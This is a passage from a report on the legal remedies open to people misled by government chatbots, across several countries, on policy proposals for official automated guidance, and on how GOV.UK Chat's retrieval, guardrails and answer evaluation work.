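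Canadian governments are also immune from negligence claims over core policy decisions, such as how to divide a budget. The choice to offer a chatbot might count as such a decision, but leaving a wrong deadline in place after staff had reported it almost certainly would not.

### Why the US government is harder to sue

The Federal Tort Claims Act allows people to sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but it has exceptions, which are now listed in the U.S. Code's *Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* title. One excludes any claim "arising out of" misrepresentation. Another excludes claims about the assessment or collection of taxes, so both could apply to a misinformed taxpayer's claim.

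The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Neustadt* (1961). The Neustadts paid $24,000 for a house in Virginia after a federal agency had appraised it at $22,750. Within a month the walls cracked because the house stood on shifting clay. The trial judge found the house was worth only $16,000 and awarded them $8,000. The Supreme Court reversed the award. It held that the Federal Tort Claims Act's bar on misrepresentation claims covers careless misstatements as well as lies, and that the couple could not avoid it by suing over the inspection instead of the appraisal report.

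The U.S. Supreme Court later limited the exception in *Block v. Neal* (1983). Onilea Neal blamed defects in her new house partly on federal employees who had failed to supervise its construction. She could sue because poor supervision had harmed her whether or not anyone told her something false. The widow can't make that argument, because the badly tested chatbot harmed her only once she believed its answer. A claim about the testing would therefore fail for the same reason as the Neustadts' claim about the inspection.

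The federal Act does not cover states or cities, which have their own rules. California's Government Code, for example, protects public bodies from liability for an employee's misrepresentation, whether negligent or intentional.

### Recovering a late claim

Some benefit laws let an agency treat a late application as if it had arrived on time. Germany's social-law claim requires no proof of fault, and it fits the widow's case well because she always met the conditions for the benefit. She would recover the 5,000 in benefits but not the 300 in interest, because the claim does not cover damages.

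To recover the interest, the widow would need a claim against the state under section 839 of the German Civil Code and Article 34 of the constitution. German courts expect officials' information to be correct, clear and complete, and the state can be liable for purely financial loss. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice even found a welfare office at fault for failing to tell a severely disabled man's mother that he might qualify for a pension. But the widow would have to show that an official was at fault. If the fault was only negligence, the state pays only what she cannot recover elsewhere, and she gets nothing if she carelessly failed to use a legal remedy that would have prevented the loss.

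The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has a similar remedy, explained in its *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation*. In one example, which is close to the invented case, Mrs Smith, a widow, asks about benefits at 60, and an employee wrongly tells her that she must be 62. She comes back two years later and learns of the mistake. The SSA can then treat her application as filed on the day she first asked, which restores two years of payments.

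The regulation requires the misinformation to have come from "one of our employees". The staff instructions in the SSA's *Misinformation* (2023) also exclude general information on the agency's website, because it does not cover exceptions or complex cases. A chatbot falls between an employee and a general web page. The widow asked a specific question and gave the relevant date, as Mrs Smith did, but she was using software. Her argument would be stronger if the chatbot were scripted, because an SSA employee might have written the false sentence, whereas no employee would have written an LLM's answer.

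The SSA does not accept a claimant's word alone as proof, and a phone caller may have little else. Oddly, a chatbot user may have an exact record of the question and answer but still lose because no employee was involved.

Canadian pension law does not have this problem on its face. Under section 66(4) of the Canada Pension Plan, if "erroneous advice" has cost someone a benefit, the minister must take the remedial action he or she considers appropriate to put that person in the position they would have been in with correct advice. The provision does not specify who or what must have given the advice. The minister must first be satisfied that the advice was wrong and caused the loss, so a saved transcript would be important evidence.

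### Penalties and interest

Tax penalties are easier to escape than the tax itself, because many of them punish carelessness, and someone who followed official information may not have been careless. The taxpayer who relied on the IRS's tool to deduct a $50,000 MBA would still owe the $11,000 in tax that she wrongly saved. Penalty relief would spare her only the usual US accuracy penalty, which is 20% of the underpaid tax, or $2,200.

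The firmest US protection is section 6404(f) of the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code*, under which the IRS must cancel a penalty caused by its own erroneous written advice. The conditions are that:

- an officer or employee of the IRS gave the advice in writing, acting in an official capacity;
- the advice answered a specific written request;
- the taxpayer reasonably relied on it;
- the penalty did not result from the taxpayer's failure to give adequate and accurate information.

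A typed question to a chatbot could count as a written request, and the reply is in writing. The obstacle is again that the reply must come from an officer or employee. The IRS also says in its Interactive Tax Assistant notice that the tool's answers do not qualify.

The IRS has chosen to extend this relief to oral advice where appropriate, according to *Introduction and Penalty Relief* (2025), a chapter of its staff manual. Supporting evidence includes a note of the question, the date and the employee's name. Staff also consider whether the IRS gave the correct information elsewhere, such as in forms or publications. That would weaken most chatbot users' claims, since the correct rule is usually somewhere on the agency's website.

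A taxpayer who fails these tests can still argue that she had reasonable cause for the error and acted in good faith. The IRS (2021) announced that this defence is available to anyone who reasonably relies on its published answers to frequently asked questions (FAQs), though the tax remains due. It promised to date its most significant FAQs and keep the old versions, so that people can find the text they relied on. The announcement does not mention chatbots, but the IRS would find it hard to justify accepting reliance on a web page while rejecting reliance on a tool that paraphrases it.

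Cauble argues that reliance on automated guidance should be one factor but not decisive. The taxpayer's background can also matter. She cites a case in which a taxpayer said he had followed the instructions on a tax form, but the Tax Court refused him the defence because he was a lawyer.

A separate defence covers a position on a tax return that has a "reasonable basis". The position must be supported by recognised legal authorities, such as statutes, regulations and court rulings, and a chatbot's answer is not one. FAQs that the IRS publishes in a fact sheet linked to a news release do count as authority, so a taxpayer whose chatbot answer repeats one of these FAQs should cite the FAQ.

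Interest is harder to escape. The US law on cancelling it covers only ministerial or managerial errors, as the Mattos discovered, and only those the IRS makes after it has written to the taxpayer about the tax in question, so a chatbot's wrong answer before the taxpayer files a return does not qualify.

For late returns, a good record may help a taxpayer more than any excuse. The IRS has long waived the penalty for a first late filing or payment, but taxpayers had to ask. WICPA's *NTA* (2025) reports that about a million people a year, most of them on lower incomes, qualified without knowing it, and that the relief would become automatic in 2026. To qualify, a taxpayer must have filed and paid on time for the previous three years, according to TaxSlayer Pro's *Requesting Administrative Relief from Specific Penalties*. A taxpayer with that record who filed late because a chatbot gave her the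 wrong deadline would therefore not have to prove what it told her.

None of this helps people who paid too much. Cauble notes that if the student with the swimming scholarship paid tax on it because of the IRS's tool and discovered the mistake after the deadline for amending her return, her reliance on the tool would not extend that deadline.

In Britain, a taxpayer can appeal against a late-filing or late-payment penalty if she had a reasonable excuse. In *Perrin* (2018), the Upper Tribunal held that the excuse must be objectively reasonable for someone in the taxpayer's position, and that ignorance of the law can qualify. A wrong deadline from an official chatbot should be a fairly good excuse, provided she files promptly once she learns the correct date. If the chatbot told her to check its answer, that would weaken her appeal, but less than it would weaken a claim for legitimate expectation,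 because the appeal doesn't require her to show that HMRC gave her a binding assurance.

Penalties for errors in a return depend instead on whether the taxpayer took reasonable care. The woman who gave her sister a house after a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat could face a penalty of up to 30% of the £23,000 tax, or £6,900, if she carelessly left the gain off her return. If a tribunal accepted that she had taken reasonable care, she would owe no penalty but would still owe the £23,000 with interest.

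Canada's rule looks the most generous to chatbot users. Section 220(3.1) of the Income Tax Act lets the tax minister cancel penalties and interest for up to ten years after the end of the relevant tax year. The Canada Revenue Agency's (CRA's) published criteria include incorrect information that it gave to a taxpayer and errors in material available to the public, so a chatbot's mistake should fit one of these. Someone who owed $4,000 and filed three months late would normally face a penalty of 8%, or $320, plus interest, and the CRA could cancel both. But the CRA can refuse, and a court that finds the refusal unreasonable will usually only order it to reconsider.

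### Payments without legal liability

Governments sometimes compensate people whom they have no legal duty to pay, though not always in full. Murdoch received £799.34, about 1% of what he said the loan had cost him, under a DWP scheme that makes "special payments" for official errors.

His loss was unusual because most of it was interest on an extortionate loan. The widow's loss is simpler, since the DWP's scheme can compensate people for benefit they missed because of the department's mistake. A British claimant in her position would have a reasonable chance of getting the 5,000 this way, and perhaps the 300 too, without having to prove a duty of care.

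Australia's Scheme for Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration covers most national government departments and agencies. Its definition of defective administration includes advice that was, in all the circumstances, incorrect or ambiguous. Unlike other grounds, this one doesn't require an unreasonable failure, such as a failure to follow procedures or set them up, so the scheme suits chatbot errors unusually well. The widow would have to show that the answer was wrong and caused her loss, and the payment would be meant to put her where she would have been without the mistake.

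The scheme is a last resort for people with no other adequate remedy, and the agency that made the mistake usually decides the claim. A dissatisfied applicant can complain to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who can recommend a payment but not order one.

A complaint to an ombudsman can still lead an agency to reconsider. The British tax authority at first rejected every claim from Neil Martin, the builder whose application its employee had filled in. After he went to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, the authority admitted to "persistent error" and offered to consider his direct costs, according to Contractor Calculator. He sued because he had lost far more than that.

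Governments can also refuse to pay the compensation an ombudsman recommends. In March 2024 the same ombudsman recommended £1,000 to £2,950 each for women because the DWP had been too slow to tell them that their pension age was rising. In December the government apologised for the delay but declined to pay. Compensation would have been expensive because so many women were affected, and the same could be true if a chatbot gave thousands of users the same wrong deadline.

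### The company that supplied the chatbot

An agency that compensates the widow may be able to recover some of the money from its supplier, depending mainly on their contract. AI suppliers commonly make the customer responsible for checking the output and cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. Suppose the agency pays 200,000 a year and the chatbot misleads 1,000 people, who lose 5,000 each. Under a cap of one year's fees, the supplier would owe at most 4% of the total loss of 5 million. It might owe nothing if the wrong deadline came from one of the agency's pages.

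The widow has no contract with the supplier, so she would have to sue in negligence. In the United States that might be easier than suing the agency, because the exceptions in the Federal Tort Claims Act protect the government but not its contractors. The supplier could reply that it shares the government's immunity because it built what the agency ordered. The standard American statement of the law, which the Supreme Court quoted in *Neustadt*, also refers to information supplied to guide people in "their business transactions", and applying for a widow's benefit is not obviously a business transaction.

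The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will not help the widow either, because she lost only money and, according to the directive's preamble, purely financial loss does not trigger liability. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove carelessness.

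Even someone who was physically harmed by a false answer might not get compensation, because the preamble also says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that this error did not make the newspaper a defective product. A claimant's lawyers would have to argue that a chatbot's false answer is a fault in the software, not just bad information.

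The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but dropped it in 2025. Claims for financial loss therefore still depend on each country's law.

### What the widow could expect

The table compares the ways she could seek relief for her loss of 5,300. The likely results are estimates because no court or agency is known to have decided such a case.

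| Route | What she would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence claim, England | Duty of care, carelessness, reasonable reliance and loss | Probably nothing |
| Negligence claim, Canada | The same, with the duty of care less settled | Uncertain, up to 5,300 |
| Negligence claim, US federal government | No route past the misrepresentation exception | Nothing |
| German social-law claim | Wrong information from the agency made her late | 5,000, if a chatbot's answer counts |
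| German state liability | An official's fault and no other way to recover the money | Perhaps the 300 |
| US deemed filing date | Misinformation from an SSA employee | Almost 5,000, if a chatbot's answer counts |
| Canada Pension Plan remedy | Erroneous advice cost her the benefit | Up to 5,000 |
| Penalty relief | A penalty to cancel | Nothing, as she has none |
| DWP special payment | An official error caused the loss | Up to 5,300, at the department's discretion |
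| Australian scheme | Incorrect advice caused the loss, and no other remedy | Up to 5,300, at the agency's discretion |
| Claim against the supplier | A duty of care owed to her by a company she never dealt with | Probably nothing |

The claimant should normally ask the agency to backdate her claim before she considers suing. Asking costs little, while a contested negligence case could cost more than the 5,300 at stake. If the agency refuses on the grounds that a chatbot is not an employee, she should appeal within the time limit, since she may not qualify for a compensation scheme if she let another remedy lapse.

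## What should an agency owe the people who use its chatbot?

Rules written before chatbots existed largely determine whether the widow recovers her money, and several protect only people whom an employee misinformed. Reformers in the United States have proposed rules specifically for automated guidance, but they disagree, mainly about whether an agency should be bound by what its chatbot told someone.

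### How far users should be able to rely on an answer

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is an independent federal agency that recommends improvements in how other agencies work. It commissioned Blank and Osofsky's study of government chatbots. In June 2022, it adopted Recommendation 2022-3, *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies*, which contains 20 recommendations that agencies don't have to follow.

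ACUS asked little of agencies on reliance. It said they should consider whether a person who relied on an automated tool in good faith should have a defence against a penalty "or other consequences for noncompliance", and should announce their position prominently. An agency that reserves the right to depart from its tool's explanation should announce that too, including in the user's written record of the conversation.

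Blank and Osofsky propose making some answers binding on the agency. The proposal covers general statements that a tool gives to everyone in the same words, without first asking about their circumstances. Their example is a reply from the immigration chatbot Emma that a trip of less than a year "usually" does not affect permanent residence.

They would not bind an agency to answers that depend on what the user entered, such as those of the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant. Such an answer can be wrong if the user's information is wrong, and people could enter false information to get the answer they want. For example, a taxpayer could enter a personal equipment purchase as a business one to be told that the cost is deductible.

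The proposal covers only statements that do not conflict with statutes, regulations or case law. It would not have bound New York to its chatbot's answer on housing vouchers, and a similar rule in Britain would not help the woman who gave her sister a house. The proposal matters where the law is unsettled or leaves officials some discretion. An immigration officer deciding whether someone had lost their residence by taking a long trip would have to respect Emma's reply, but could still treat that person as an exception because the reply said "usually".

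It also suits older tools better than retrieval-augmented ones. GOV.UK Chat may not ask the user anything, but it writes a new answer to each question, and the question may contain personal facts. It is hard to say whether the reply to "Do I owe tax if I give my sister a house?" is a general statement or a personal one. An alternative is to bind the agency to the official page the answer is based on, which is close to what *Hotelbeds* already allows in England.

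Blank and Osofsky's other proposal is easier to justify. Anyone who reasonably relied on an automated answer, general or personal, could use that reliance as a defence against penalties but would still have to pay the tax. If the IRS's tool misled 1,000 people in the same way as the taxpayer with the MBA, the defence would cost the government at most $2.2 million in lost penalties, compared with $11 million for honouring the deductions.

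Blank and Osofsky think people would rarely abuse this defence. Reliance has to be reasonable, so the defence would fail for someone who entered false information. Tax law also sometimes requires people to disclose the source they relied on before they can use it as a defence. That requirement could exclude honest users too, since someone who gets her tax information from a chatbot is unlikely to know about it.

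### The case for each position

The main argument for protecting users is that agencies encourage them to rely on these tools. Blank and Osofsky, in *How Should the Government's Automated Legal Guidance Evolve?*, describe agencies as trying "to have it both ways". In their view, the IRS words its notice obscurely because it wants neither to promise that people can rely on the answers nor to scare them away. They cite the law professor Kristin Hickman, who calls agencies "willfully blind" to the public's reliance and warns that people may eventually lose faith in the agencies.

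The argument is stronger when people have nowhere else to ask. An agency that has removed its phone staff can't reasonably tell people that they should have checked with a person. Blank and Osofsky report in *Automating Federal Agencies* that the Trump administration proposed replacing many federal workers with automated systems, and that chatbots might soon answer millions of questions about student loans.

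ACUS's weaker wording has practical advantages. ACUS was addressing agencies that deal with matters as different as taxes, immigration and veterans' benefits, and a single defence might not fit all of them. Agencies also cannot waive some penalties because they are fixed by statute. If an agency announced its position, people would at least not have to guess. Participants in Cauble's survey were also divided about phone advice. In two scenarios, 43% and 45% expected a taxpayer who had followed wrong advice from the IRS helpline to escape a penalty.

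But an agency could follow this recommendation by considering a defence and rejecting it. Blank and Osofsky's interviews suggest that many would. Some officials believed that users did not rely on the tools, and one said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", a belief that leaves little reason to offer users a defence.

### Would agencies offer less help?

The best-known objection to binding answers comes from *OPM v. Richmond*, the case of the retired welder who lost six months of his pension. The US Supreme Court warned that if employees' statements bound the government, agencies might limit their liability by giving "not more reliable advice, but less advice". This would hurt poorer people most because they cannot afford private advice. The Court also expected endless litigation over real and imagined misinformation. An agency worried about liability could easily switch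 off its chatbot, or instruct it to qualify every answer until the answers were useless.

Justice Marshall, dissenting, replied that such claims had been possible for almost 30 years with no noticeable drain on public money. He added that courts could reserve relief for serious injustices. His point about cost is less reassuring for chatbots, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people.

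Two examples, neither involving a chatbot, suggest that an agency can give some protection to people who rely on its information and still keep publishing it. The IRS has accepted since 2021 that reasonable reliance on its published FAQs can be a defence against penalties, and it still publishes them. Dutch courts can hold the country's tax authority to general information that was wrong, and the authority still publishes guidance.

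Agencies may fear public humiliation, which no rule against reliance can prevent, more than legal risk. Zelenak argued in *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance* (2025) that this fear kept them from using generative chatbots. He thought there was practically no chance that a federal agency would offer one soon. America.gov opened in September 2026, so the fear was weaker than he supposed. But users had no general right to rely on its answers when it opened, so its launch does not show how agencies would behave if they were liable.

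Agencies already hedge even when their chatbots' answers don't bind them, as Emma's "usually" shows, and some hedging improves the answers. Liability might have led GOV.UK Chat's designers to put the income limit in the first line of its answer about winter fuel payments. The objection is strongest against a rule that makes agencies pay for every error. It is weak against a penalty defence, which costs much less and leaves the law as it is. A penalty defence seems a reasonable minimum for any official chatbot that answers questions about legal duties.

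Such a defence would still depend on the staff who applied it. Nina Olson represented taxpayers' interests inside the IRS as National Taxpayer Advocate from 2001 to 2019. In *Reflections on Automated Agencies*, she describes a decision tree that IRS employees used to judge whether taxpayers had reasonable cause for an error. In a 2010 IRS study, employees using the tool reached the wrong result in 55% of cases, although they believed they had been right every time.

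People who need an answer they can rely on may do better with a written reply from an official. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024) covers such replies, including how people can request them and how agencies should draft them. A chatbot could direct users to this service when a lot of money or someone's immigration status is at stake.

### A transcript that lasts long enough

To make any later claim, a user first needs proof of what the chatbot said. ACUS recommends that agencies let users obtain a written record with the date and time, and Blank and Osofsky want it to include everything the user entered. The recommendation seems to have had some effect, since Blank and Osofsky report that the Interactive Tax Assistant offered no downloadable record until ACUS adopted the recommendation. HMRC lets users of its digital assistant print the conversation or save it as a PDF with working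 links. But the links open the current version of each page, so a user who wants to prove what the official guidance said at the time should save the page as well.

A transcript can also weaken a claim, because it shows which facts the user left out and may show the warnings they received. If the agency follows ACUS's advice, the transcript will include a notice that the agency may depart from the answer.

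GOV.UK Chat's retention periods are short compared with the time limits in tax law. Suppose a landlord asks it on 1 June 2026 whether he has to declare some rent, gets a wrong answer and leaves the rent off his tax return.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | The chatbot gives the wrong answer |
| 30 August 2026 | The conversation reaches the 90-day limit in his app |
| 1 June 2027 | The government's log reaches the 12-month limit |
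| 31 January 2028 | His online return for the 2026–27 tax year is due |
| 5 April 2031 | HMRC's usual time limit for assessing that year ends |

Both records could be gone eight months before his return is due and nearly four years before HMRC's usual time limit runs out. Even while the log exists, the government may have trouble finding his conversation because, according to Which?, it stores the data separately from One Login identities, the accounts people use to sign in to public services.

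Keeping every conversation for five years would solve the landlord's problem but create a privacy risk for every user. It would be better to offer each user a dated copy with a code the agency can use to verify it. The landlord could then keep his own evidence, and the agency could delete its copy on schedule.

### An archive of what changed

A public archive of past answers would help people who did not save a transcript. If the widow could show that the agency's scripted chatbot gave everyone a twelve-month deadline in the week she asked, the agency could hardly dispute her account. ACUS recommends a searchable archive that identifies and explains each update, and Blank and Osofsky would also put an effective date on every answer. They found no agency that did either.

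Sarah Lawsky, a law professor writing on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, Notice & Comment, points out that the public cannot find out when an agency last changed a tool's prewritten text. She recommends that agencies publish the code and all possible outputs, with a record of every change. The US government has already published almost all the code of Direct File, its program for filing tax returns online.

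A 2002 IRS change shows what can go wrong without public notice. Olson recounts that the agency told its programmers to apply an old English rule under which a person reaches an age on the day before their birthday. A child born on 1 January therefore turned 19 on 31 December, and the parents could lose tax benefits for the whole year. The change affected more than 40,000 tax returns before the IRS reversed it. The IRS made the change in software for processing returns, but an agency can also change a chatbot's instructions without public notice. Olson suspects that similar changes that affect only a few people never get fixed.

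A generative chatbot's answers are harder to archive than scripted ones because they do not exist until someone asks a question. ACUS wants agencies to publish the questions and answers of scripted tools, and to explain the learning process of tools whose answers change over time. A retrieval-augmented chatbot fits neither description well, since its answers can vary even when the system has not changed. A useful archive would keep the source pages, the standing instructions and the name of the model in use on each date. Those records could prove that a page contained an error on the day someone asked, but running the question again would not prove what that person read.

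### Reporting and correcting errors

ACUS also recommends that users be able to report errors and that agencies correct them promptly. GOV.UK Chat has a feedback option in a menu beside the text box. HMRC lets users report incorrect information to its development team. The team also reviews conversations every two weeks and prioritizes fixing inaccurate or misleading content.

HMRC's assistant handles roughly 15,000 interactions a day, so more than 200,000 could take place in the two weeks between reviews. Only a small fraction would involve any particular error, but a wrong answer about a filing deadline in late January could still reach many people before anyone noticed.

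Error reports can matter in a later claim because they show what the agency knew and when. Someone misled by a new chatbot error may struggle to prove carelessness, but it would be much easier if the agency had received a report of the same error a month earlier and done nothing. In New York, for example, a landlord misled about vouchers in May 2024 could have pointed to the investigation published that March. The agency should record when each report arrived and what it did in response.

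Users cannot be the main safeguard, since few of them can recognise a wrong answer. HMRC explains in its assistant's public record, under a heading for appeals and review, that users can ask several questions or rephrase them. That may help if the software misunderstood the question, but rephrasing will not reveal that an official wrote the wrong deadline.

### Telling people who got a wrong answer

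Neither ACUS nor Blank and Osofsky proposed that agencies notify people who received a wrong answer, though this could prevent more harm than any of the other duties. The invented widow had three months to apply, but the chatbot told her she had twelve. If the agency discovered the error in her second month and told her, she could still apply on time and lose nothing, whereas a perfect transcript would only help her argue about the money afterwards.

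The difficulty is finding the people affected. The IRS could identify the families hurt by its 2002 change because it had their tax returns. HMRC's assistant does not require users to log in, and New York planned to delete its chatbot's data within 30 days.

An agency could still reach many users without learning who they are. GOV.UK Chat's designers could perhaps attach a correction to the original answer while it is still in the app, and alert the user's phone. A website chatbot could offer to email corrections to anyone who left an address. For everyone else, the agency could publish a list of serious errors and the dates the chatbot made them. People who had not kept a transcript could also use that list as evidence.

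A notice would also affect people's legal position. Someone who learns of the error and ignores it can no longer claim to be relying on the original answer, and a British taxpayer with a reasonable excuse for filing late would have to file promptly. The notice should therefore explain how to put things right and give any deadline. A vague message that some recent answers may have been inaccurate could take away users' excuse without telling them what to correct.

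### What the rules in force require

Binding rules add little protection for people who use an ordinary information chatbot. Most are about telling users that they are dealing with AI, or apply only when AI helps make official decisions.

US federal agencies must follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. It sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. These include testing before launch, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. A tool that decides benefit claims would clearly qualify, but a chatbot that only explains the rules probably would not, because an official still makes the decision. The memorandum appears to be aimed at agencies' decisions, not at a person's decision not to apply,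 even if a chatbot's false answer was the main reason for it.

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty does not include warning users that an answer may be wrong. The Act's heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits. A chatbot that explains who can claim a housing benefit is therefore probably not high-risk, but one that assesses a person's entitlement from their income and rent might be.

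Whether the Act covers a chatbot could depend more on how the software is designed than on how it affects the user. A decision tree like the IRS's gives answers that seem personal, but the Act probably would not treat it as AI if people wrote every rule it follows. The high-risk duties are not due to apply to benefit systems until December 2027. Even then, authorities will only have to keep a system's logs for six months, whereas GOV.UK Chat already keeps its own for a year.

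In Britain, government policy requires central departments to publish a transparency record for algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. The records contain useful details that agencies might not otherwise volunteer. HMRC's record shows that in a March 2025 test its assistant correctly recognised 83.03% of questions on subjects it was meant to know. But departments write their own records, which can be inconsistent. HMRC's gives the same total, 5.48 million uses, for the calendar year 2024 in one place and for part of the 2024–25 tax year in another.

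Some US states have AI disclosure laws specifically for government. Since 2025, California has required state agencies to tell people when generative AI produced a communication about services or benefits, and how to reach a human employee. Since January 2026, Texas has required government agencies to disclose that a person is interacting with AI, even if it is obvious. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas law, so a resident misled by a city chatbot could not sue under it. An agency that displays the notice complies with the disclosure rule even if its chatbot then gives the resident the wrong deadline.

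## Which checks on sources and answers reduce errors?

An agency can make a chatbot's answers more accurate by choosing better source pages, improving the search, checking the finished answer, or not leaving the most important wording and calculations to the LLM. Telling residents that they are talking to AI does not improve accuracy. Each of the four measures catches some errors and misses others. The largest gains in recent tax experiments came from moving the calculation into tested code, but that works only for rules a computer can calculate.

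### One question through GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service has published much of GOV.UK Chat's code and many of its design notes, so outsiders can follow a question through the system. The chatbot wrongly answered a question from LITRG about tax on a house given to a sister, and following it through shows which errors each step can catch.

Before anyone asks the chatbot a question, software filters the GOV.UK pages it can use. In October 2025 the filter kept about 100,000 of more than 700,000 pages, according to DSIT. It prioritises authoritative, up-to-date sources and excludes types of document that are likely to contain personal data. The Government Digital Service's *Message Queue consumption* explains that the software also deletes withdrawn pages and updates its index whenever an editor publishes a change. This keeps out last year's tax rates if someone has withdrawn the old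 page, but it can't detect errors in a live page. If an unexpected fault occurs while the software is processing a change, it discards the change and does not retry, so the chatbot could keep using the old text until a developer intervenes. If a rule appears only in an excluded document, such as one of HMRC's manuals, no later step can recover it.

The software then splits each page at its headings, which produces about seven passages per page, and keeps the headings attached. Suppose the sentence "You do not pay tax on the gift" stands under the heading "Spouses and civil partners". Without its heading, the sentence would seem to cover gifts to a sister too. The team rejected a Google search product partly because it could split pages only by size (Government Digital Service, *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval*, 2025). Keeping the headings does not help if a rule's exception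 is in another section, because the search may return the rule without the exception.

Semantic search can match a question about "giving" a house to a passage about "disposing of an asset", but a passage on gifts to a husband resembles that question almost as closely as one on gifts to other relatives. The system then re-ranks the results using weights for each document type, which the team worked out with content specialists. This should put current guidance above an old announcement, but it is unlikely to help choose between two passages from the same guidance page, since they share a document type.

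The LLM receives the passages in labelled fields for the text, page description and headings, with an instruction to rely only on GOV.UK guidance. This makes it less likely to mix up sources or answer from its training data. It could still misapply a passage, for example by applying a rule for spouses to a sister.

The LLM must also cite the passages it used. The Government Digital Service says this prevents invented links. But an answer that cited the rule for spouses would still be wrong, even though the link would be genuine, current and on the right subject.

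Finally, another call to an LLM checks the answer before the user sees it. The agency added this check after testers provoked bad answers that it did not think better instructions could prevent, according to the Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024). Its *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* lists personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what the check looks for. DSIT's record adds tone and quality. Neither document mentions checking whether the answer is true or follows from the passages, so a polite, confident and false "no" about the house would pass all the published tests. The full list of rules is private and may include such a check.

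The safety checks seem to work against the problems they target. In two pilots, users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate answer, and the Government Digital Service reports that its checks stopped them all. But the checks add to the time users wait for an answer, which averaged 10.7 seconds. Showing users the first words sooner would mean redesigning some of the checks.

The agency credits its improved accuracy to both data scientists and better models but does not separate their effects, so another government cannot tell from its account whether to spend money on re-ranking or on a newer model. The agency could probably measure each effect, since the Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat-evaluation* describes a tool that tests components one at a time against expected outputs.

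### How the agency scores answers

The Government Digital Service combines automated tests, expert review and live monitoring. For the automated tests, its staff have paired each sample question with an "ideal answer". An LLM scores the chatbot's answer for groundedness by comparing it with the passages the search returned. It also scores factual precision (accuracy) and factual recall (completeness) by comparing the chatbot's answer with the ideal one.

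An invented example shows why one score is not enough. A government page on a heating grant for pensioners contains four facts: the grant is £300, the agency pays it into a bank account, household income must be below £35,000, and applications close on 31 March. The search returns only the passage with the amount and the payment method. The chatbot answers, "Pensioners can get a £300 heating grant, paid into their bank account."

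| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 2 of 2 claims match the retrieved passage | 100% |
| Factual precision | 2 of 2 claims match the ideal answer | 100% |
| Factual recall | 2 of 4 facts in the ideal answer appear | 50% |

The answer is fully grounded, but it misleads a pensioner with an income of £40,000 and anyone who plans to apply in April. The problem shows up only in the recall score. If the page left out an exception, the omission would not affect the recall score unless someone had checked the ideal answer against the law.

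Automated groundedness scores can also be too generous. The code for one appears in a contribution to GOV.UK Chat's public repository by a developer with the username chaecramb (2025), in *Add faithfulness metric*. An LLM lists the facts in the sources and the claims in the answer, then gives each claim a verdict of "yes", "no" or "idk" (I don't know). The score is:

**Faithfulness = claims the sources do not contradict ÷ all claims**

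If an answer makes ten claims, of which the sources support six, contradict one and do not mention three, it scores 0.9. A stricter measure that counted only supported claims would give 0.6. Under the lenient measure, an invented fee lowers the score only if the source gives a different fee.

In one published test run, the chatbot answered a question about applying for a passport, but a bug kept the source text from reaching the judge. The judge returned nine verdicts, all "idk", and the answer scored a perfect 1.0 with the explanation that it "fully aligns with the retrieval context". A colleague later traced the bug to the test command, which had looked for the sources in a database where they had never been saved. This was a developer's test and not the source of the 90% accuracy figure. But the lenient scoring was deliberate, because the code follows DeepEval, a widely available evaluation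 toolkit that by default counts ambiguous claims as faithful. DeepEval has an optional setting that stops this, and an agency whose users act on its answers about fees and deadlines should use it.

Automated judges can also fail good answers. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025), written by the developer of a chatbot for impact assessments, reports that this happened often, apparently because the reference answers were longer or shorter than the chatbot's.

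High agreement between an LLM judge and human reviewers can be weak evidence that the judge detects bad answers if nearly all the answers tested are good. In *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration*, Cruz Degante (2026) evaluates a chatbot he designed for the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. In two samples of 40 answers each, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 37 and 36. But the reviewers had rated 38 and 37 of those answers as fully faithful, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them on one more answer in each sample. A statistic that allows for chance agreement gave a better result, but it can't be precise with only two or three faulty answers per sample. An agency needs to test a judge on many bad answers to find out whether it detects them.

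Expert review costs more, but a tax specialist can notice that the official page itself is incomplete. The Government Digital Service uses content designers and specialists from other departments. Its live monitoring flags possible problems for staff, but the person who received a flagged answer may already have acted on it, so monitoring mainly protects people who ask later.

### Better search and second attempts

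Several experiments measure the effect of search alone, with mixed results. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025), retrieving passages from the regulations improved GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.9%, while putting the full regulations into the prompt barely helped. Selecting the relevant passages evidently mattered more than having the full text.

*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) tested systems on 300 questions about AI policy documents. Training the search software improved several measures of retrieval, but the best combination of search and a small model was only marginally more accurate than the baseline. GPT-5.4, a much larger model, did substantially better without web search. That result may not carry over to a benefits agency, whose rates and thresholds can change after a model's training ends.

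Cruz Degante added the parts of his search system one at a time and counted how often the right official record came first for 130 questions:

| Search system | Right record first |
|---|---|
| Semantic search alone | 30 (23%) |
| With keyword search added | 47 (36%) |
| With bonuses for matching titles and similar signals | 109 (84%) |
| Full system | 119 (92%) |

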